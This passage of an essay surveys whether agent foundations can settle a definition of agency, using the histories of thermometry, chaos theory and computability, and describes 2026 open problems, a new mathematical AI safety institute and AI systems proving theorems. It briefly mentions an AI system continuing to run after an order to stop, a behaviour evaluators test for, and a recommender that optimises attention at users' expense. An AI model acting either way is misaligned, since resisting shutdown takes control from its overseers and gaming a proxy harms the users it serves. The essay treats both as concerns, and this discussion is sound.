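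The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang explains how scientists got around this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They started with the sensations of hot and cold and built instruments that mostly agreed with them. They then used the instruments to correct the sensations. If someone moves one hand from cold water and the other from hot water into a lukewarm bowl, the bowl feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what their hands felt, but now they had good reason to trust the thermometer over their hands. Chang calls this gradual improvement "epistemic iteration".

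In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without assuming which one was right. He required each type to be "comparable", meaning thermometers of that type should agree with one another. Mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass gave readings several degrees apart at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred them. His test didn't show that air thermometers gave the true temperature, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, dealt with that problem by defining temperature through the theory of heat engines, and scientists used his definition to make small corrections to gas thermometers.

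Regnault's test would suit agent foundations, because nobody knows the true degree of agency of any system. Researchers could apply a definition to the same system in two ways that the definition treats as equally good. If the results differed, the definition would be incomplete. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition has this problem when a detailed diagram of a system shows two agents and a coarser diagram shows one. Everitt and colleagues' score did better, since the models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks.

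A measurement improves a concept only if people keep checking one against the other. Levine gives the example of a website whose developers want its recommendations to benefit users. They never define "benefit", and measure the time users spend on the site instead. Recommendations that leave people angry or addicted can score well because they hold people's attention. An engineer who looked only at the score would think the system was improving.

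### Chaos

Chaos theory, which Alex Altair and Elizabeth discussed because it is also largely mathematical, may be a closer comparison. Elizabeth hoped it would connect subjects as different as weather, eye movements and dripping taps, but wasn't yet confident that the connections were useful. Altair had the impression that people had noticed some very simple equations behaving in ways that were partly predictable and partly not. The concept of chaos then helped them work out which systems they could expect to predict.

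Robert Devaney published an influential definition in 1989. A simple rule illustrates it. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. Think of the numbers as arranged in a circle, so that 0.999 is next to 0. Devaney's definition has three conditions:

1. **Sensitivity.** However close a starting point is to its neighbours, some of them eventually move at least a fixed distance away from it. If two numbers differ by a millionth, they differ by about 0.26 after 18 doublings.
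2. **Transitivity.** Every region, however small, contains points that eventually reach any other region. A stretch of the circle 0.001 long covers the whole circle after ten doublings.
3. **Dense periodic points.** Every region contains points that return to where they started. Every fraction with a denominator of 1,023 returns within ten doublings, and every number is within 0.0005 of one of these fractions.

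In 1992 John Banks and colleagues proved that the first condition follows from the other two if the system has infinitely many points. Roughly, their argument starts with any point and a repeating path that stays well away from it. Because periodic points are dense, some point near the original keeps returning to its own start. By transitivity, another nearby point reaches the distant path and follows it for a while. At some moment the first is back at its start while the second is far away, so at least one of them has separated from the original point. The argument fails for a system that visits, say, three positions in turn, because none of them has close neighbours.

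This was surprising because most people associate chaos with sensitivity. The result also made the definition less dependent on an observer's choices. Whether a system is sensitive can depend on how someone measures distance, while the other two conditions depend only on which points are near which. Banks and colleagues' result therefore means that an infinite system that meets Devaney's definition under one measure of distance also meets it under any other that keeps the same points near each other. A similar theorem about agency would partly answer Abel and colleagues, who think that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference.

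Researchers still use other definitions of chaos and have built the subject without settling on a single one. One of these definitions requires nearby paths to separate exponentially on average. Physicists can estimate the rate of separation from measurements, but they can't check whether a real fluid has periodic points everywhere. Some systems are chaotic under one definition but not another, but researchers accept the same standard examples, such as the doubling rule, and have proved theorems that connect some of the definitions.

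### Life and intelligence

Biologists have no agreed definition of life. NASA has used "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", but a single mule is alive and can't reproduce, let alone evolve. A virus can evolve but can't sustain itself outside a cell. Biologists still worked out the structure of DNA and how cells make proteins without an agreed definition. A doctor deciding whether a patient is alive and a scientist looking for life on Mars need different criteria, and neither has much reason to adopt the other's.

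Intelligence has even more definitions, and in 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy of them. They also proposed an exact one, a system's average performance across all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, and the measure isn't useful to people who design intelligence tests for children.

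Claude Shannon's theory of information was much more successful. Altair points out that Shannon derived his measure from assumptions people found reasonable, then proved theorems that were clearly useful for building communications systems. Engineers could use these theorems to work out how much information a noisy line could carry, even if they had no interest in what information really was. Regnault's work also had a practical use, since the French government wanted accurate data for steam engines.

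The table compares agent foundations with these cases.

| What helped produce agreement | Historical example | Agent foundations in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent definitions proved equivalent | Definitions of computability by Church, Gödel and Turing | Utility maximisation and active inference partly overlap, but most definitions disagree about thermostats |
| Measurements and concepts that correct each other | Thermometers and the theory of heat | Several measures of goal-directedness, which researchers have tried on small grids and toy blocks |
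| Outsiders with a problem to solve | Hilbert's question, steam engines and telephone lines | Evaluators of AI systems, who can already use METR's time horizon |

The delivery robot can still choose different roads depending on which of the two theories in the first row it follows, whereas Church's and Gödel's definitions of computability cover exactly the same functions.

### Whether computation is an exception

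Altair's comparison with Turing may be too hopeful, because computation may be unusually easy to define. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasted computation with metaphilosophy in a comment on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Leahy doubted that the word referred to anything coherent, and thought there might be no correct way to do philosophy. In computation, he said, people had found a deep equivalence between different approaches.

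The critic of Altair's 2025 post applied Leahy's contrast to agency. People have intuitions about many things but have found neat definitions for only some of them. Comparing agency with computation alone assumes that agency can also be neatly defined.

Another reader on LessWrong suggested that agency might be more like the complex systems in biology. Researchers can prove some general results about such systems, but they have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. For example, biologists first observed that larger animals use less energy per kilogram, and theorists then explained the pattern by studying how blood vessels and similar networks distribute resources.

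One reply to Leahy's argument is that computation didn't look tidy to everyone beforehand. When Gödel rejected Church's proposal, mathematicians couldn't be sure that their definitions would coincide. Temperature looked untidy for much longer. People can therefore come to agree on a definition after a long period in which nobody could have known they would.

A definition of agency could settle which systems are agents without helping an inspector find their goals. Turing's definition of computation has a similar limit. It settled which functions a machine can compute, but it is little help in working out what a particular neural network has learned. A commenter on *paradigms for computation* calls Turing machines just one of many ways to understand computation, and points out that the theoretical limits on how well programs can learn give no useful information about realistic machine learning.

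These replies show that the critic can't rule out a neat definition, but they don't make one likely. For each concept that became exact after decades of confusion, there may be many that never did, and historians have less reason to write about those. The best evidence for a neat definition would be researchers in agent foundations repeatedly arriving at equivalent definitions from different starting points, which mostly hasn't happened so far.

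Specialists have not settled whether agency is a good way of thinking abstractly about AI or, if it is, what agency means. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* lists this among the questions for discussion at an alignment workshop in December 2025.

### Shared problems and checked proofs

Researchers can agree on which problems to solve before they agree on definitions. Levine's survey, dated September 2026, contains eight open problems for mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. Many more are in a public repository that accepts solutions, corrections and new problems.

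One of the eight is a version of the problem in the maze example. A system trained to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a corridor could learn to go to the coin or just to go right. The problem is to calculate the probability that the network still learns to go right if its trainers put the coin somewhere else in a small fraction of training runs. The answer is known for the simplest linear systems, where it depends on how the trainers represent the corridor to the system. Levine says the problem is unsolved for a network with only two units in its middle layer, even if the coin never moves in training.

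Another problem is to find out how many experiments it would take to extract a world-model from an agent's choices using Richens and Everitt's method. The method assumes that an observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action, but a real observer sees only one action at a time and has to estimate the probabilities. If the agent takes an action about half the time, the observer needs about 2,500 trials to estimate that probability with a typical error of 0.01, and about 250,000 for an error of 0.001.

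These problems would make good exemplars in Kuhn's sense, because researchers from different schools could work on them and recognise a solution. But they also show the limits of this approach. Only one of the eight includes finding a definition, and it is for a quantity that describes stages of training, not for an agent.

Shared problems also give researchers more chances to find one another's mistakes. One of Levine's problems concerns FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also causes trouble for the agent choosing between five and ten dollars, then implies that such a proof exists.

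A real program can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Andrew Critch published a version of the theorem for limited searches in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, and Levine's problem is to determine how long the searches have to be. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof while checking this problem for Levine, and it proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions. Other researchers have since proved a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

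Peer review had missed the gap, which remained in the published paper for seven years. Harwood and Gillen soon found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, which had appeared on a forum without formal review. These examples suggest that motivated readers matter more than where a proof appears, though two cases can't show which system is better. Lean makes such checking more reliable. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains, collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and includes verdicts on some submitted solutions to Levine's problems.

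However, Lean can't check whether a definition captures the right concept. Levine imagines a mathematician who uses an AI system to prove inequalities and gets a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than intended. Someone could likewise prove in Lean that a network contains no optimiser, using a definition of "optimiser" that leaves out the dangerous ones.

### New institutions

Mathematicians who want to work on AI safety have more places to do so than when MIRI closed its team. The largest new one is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Its scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, in July 2026.

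In September, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that MAISI would bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people developing the most advanced models. Its first US$10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI a twentieth of that amount in 2016 after finding MIRI's research unimpressive. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman founded the institute with Critch and that it is still looking for other donors. The first research semester starts in January 2027.

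MAISI's scope is much wider than agent foundations. It aims to quantify AI risks and develop reusable methods, and it is hiring theorists from computer science and physics as well as mathematics. Many of them may study how networks learn and never need a definition of an agent. The same is true of *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, a six-week programme that the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran in late 2025. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* in Toronto has advertised fellowships with mentoring from both mathematicians and AI safety researchers, which is close to the arrangement MacDermott suggested.

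The main benefit for agent foundations may be that these mathematicians don't belong to any of its schools. If a probability theorist and a logician who had never read MIRI's work arrived at equivalent definitions of a goal, that would be much stronger evidence for the definition than agreement between two members of one school. MAISI could lose some of this benefit by putting everyone in the same place at the start, since they would soon pick up one another's assumptions. The professors would also have to find the question worth their time, and a semester is short for a problem that specialists have failed to solve for more than a decade.

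### Whether AI systems can do the work

By the time MAISI's first semester begins, AI systems may be able to do much of the mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May 2026. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had also disproved one, finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, then its next family of models, had solved ten major open problems. The company described several of them as "of broad interest across mathematics as a whole". Tsimerman expects that AI will very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians do now.

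Researchers in agent foundations have had less success. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, an online discussion that began in early 2026, Wentworth wrote that Lorell tried to hand work to a language model at least once a day on average. Wentworth found the models most useful as a better search engine for finding known facts that bore on a problem. They could sometimes complete a technical proof by combining a few such facts. For anything new they were "almost always useless", because they put relevant-sounding words together in ways that made no sense. Lorell said the models had greatly sped up the pair's programming.

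Someone asked whether Fable and Sol differed from earlier models. Lorell said they were better at what earlier models could already do, but that he was still testing them and the "jury's still out" on new theory. The earlier verdict is therefore weak evidence about the newest models, and it came from two people working on one research programme.

These reports may differ because solving a stated problem is not the same as deciding what to state. The mathematician Martin Hairer told a student that he had not seen a plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new concept, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He said this by February, before the results in geometry and algebra, but those results don't directly contradict him because they answered questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly.

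Faster proofs would still help people choose definitions, since much of that work consists of trying a definition and seeing what follows from it. Suppose a project spends 20 per cent of its time proving theorems and 80 per cent choosing definitions. If an AI system could prove the theorems almost instantly and nothing else changed, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast. But suppose half of the time spent on definitions goes on working out their consequences, and the AI system can do that almost instantly too. Only 40 per cent of the original work would remain, and the project would go 2.5 times as fast.

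An AI system might have found within minutes that one of the conditions in Devaney's definition of chaos was redundant. It could also look for counterexamples to a proposed definition of agency, or try to prove that two definitions are equivalent. Judging whether Devaney's definition was what physicists needed would be much harder, because no theorem settles that.

Theorems may also become a worse guide to good definitions. Carnap valued a concept that led to many theorems, partly because people would only prove them if they found the concept useful enough. If an AI system can prove a hundred theorems overnight about any definition, even a bad definition will lead to many theorems. Levine has already seen something similar with open problems. In July 2026 Fable produced about 200 pages of them in a single night. Levine had Sol check whether they were really open, properly stated and plausibly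 relevant to safety, and he put the ones that passed into the repository. Mathematicians now have to decide which of those are worth working on.

### Agreeing early or keeping several definitions

If researchers agreed on a definition early, they could use each other's theorems, and engineers could compare measurements from different laboratories. Newcomers would also have a clear place to begin.

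In the historical cases, early agreement could have helped or done harm depending on what people agreed on, and nobody could have known which without the later work. If Gödel had accepted Church's definition in 1934, mathematicians would have had the right class of functions two years sooner, though without Turing's explanation of why it was right. If everyone had adopted the mercury thermometer before Regnault compared different kinds of glass, they would have built errors of several degrees into their high-temperature measurements.

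Keeping several definitions of chaos has worked well because researchers know how some of them are related and choose the one that suits their problem. Agent foundations also has several definitions, but few theorems connecting them. A researcher who uses causal diagrams usually can't tell what their results imply for someone who measures optimisation in bits. Proving such connections would probably be more useful at present than choosing a single definition, and AI systems are starting to do this kind of well-defined work well.

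Some important results may not depend on a definition of agency, so people could accept them whatever they think an agent is. Conitzer's slides describe one such result, an informal theorem about assistants that give advice. For example, one person asks for effective ways to make a coworker unhappy. Another suspects a coworker of planning this and asks for the same advice in order to prepare. If the assistant can't take into account who is asking, it can't help the second person as much as possible without doing the same for the first.

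One commenter on Altair's post expected no final theory of agents. In the commenter's view, the study of thinking already exists and includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Pascal's on probability. Like mathematics, it will keep gaining new branches, some of which will settle particular questions. That outcome seems at least as likely as everyone accepting a single framework at once, and it would still allow exact definitions of narrower ideas such as search or corrigibility.

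Evaluators and lawmakers can't always wait for theorists to agree on a definition. An evaluator testing whether a system accepts shutdown can choose a definition for that test alone, and change it before the next test if it misses something. A legal definition is much harder to change, and companies will design their products around it. Lawmakers who need a definition soon should name the behaviour that worries them, such as continuing to run after an order to stop, without using the word "agent".
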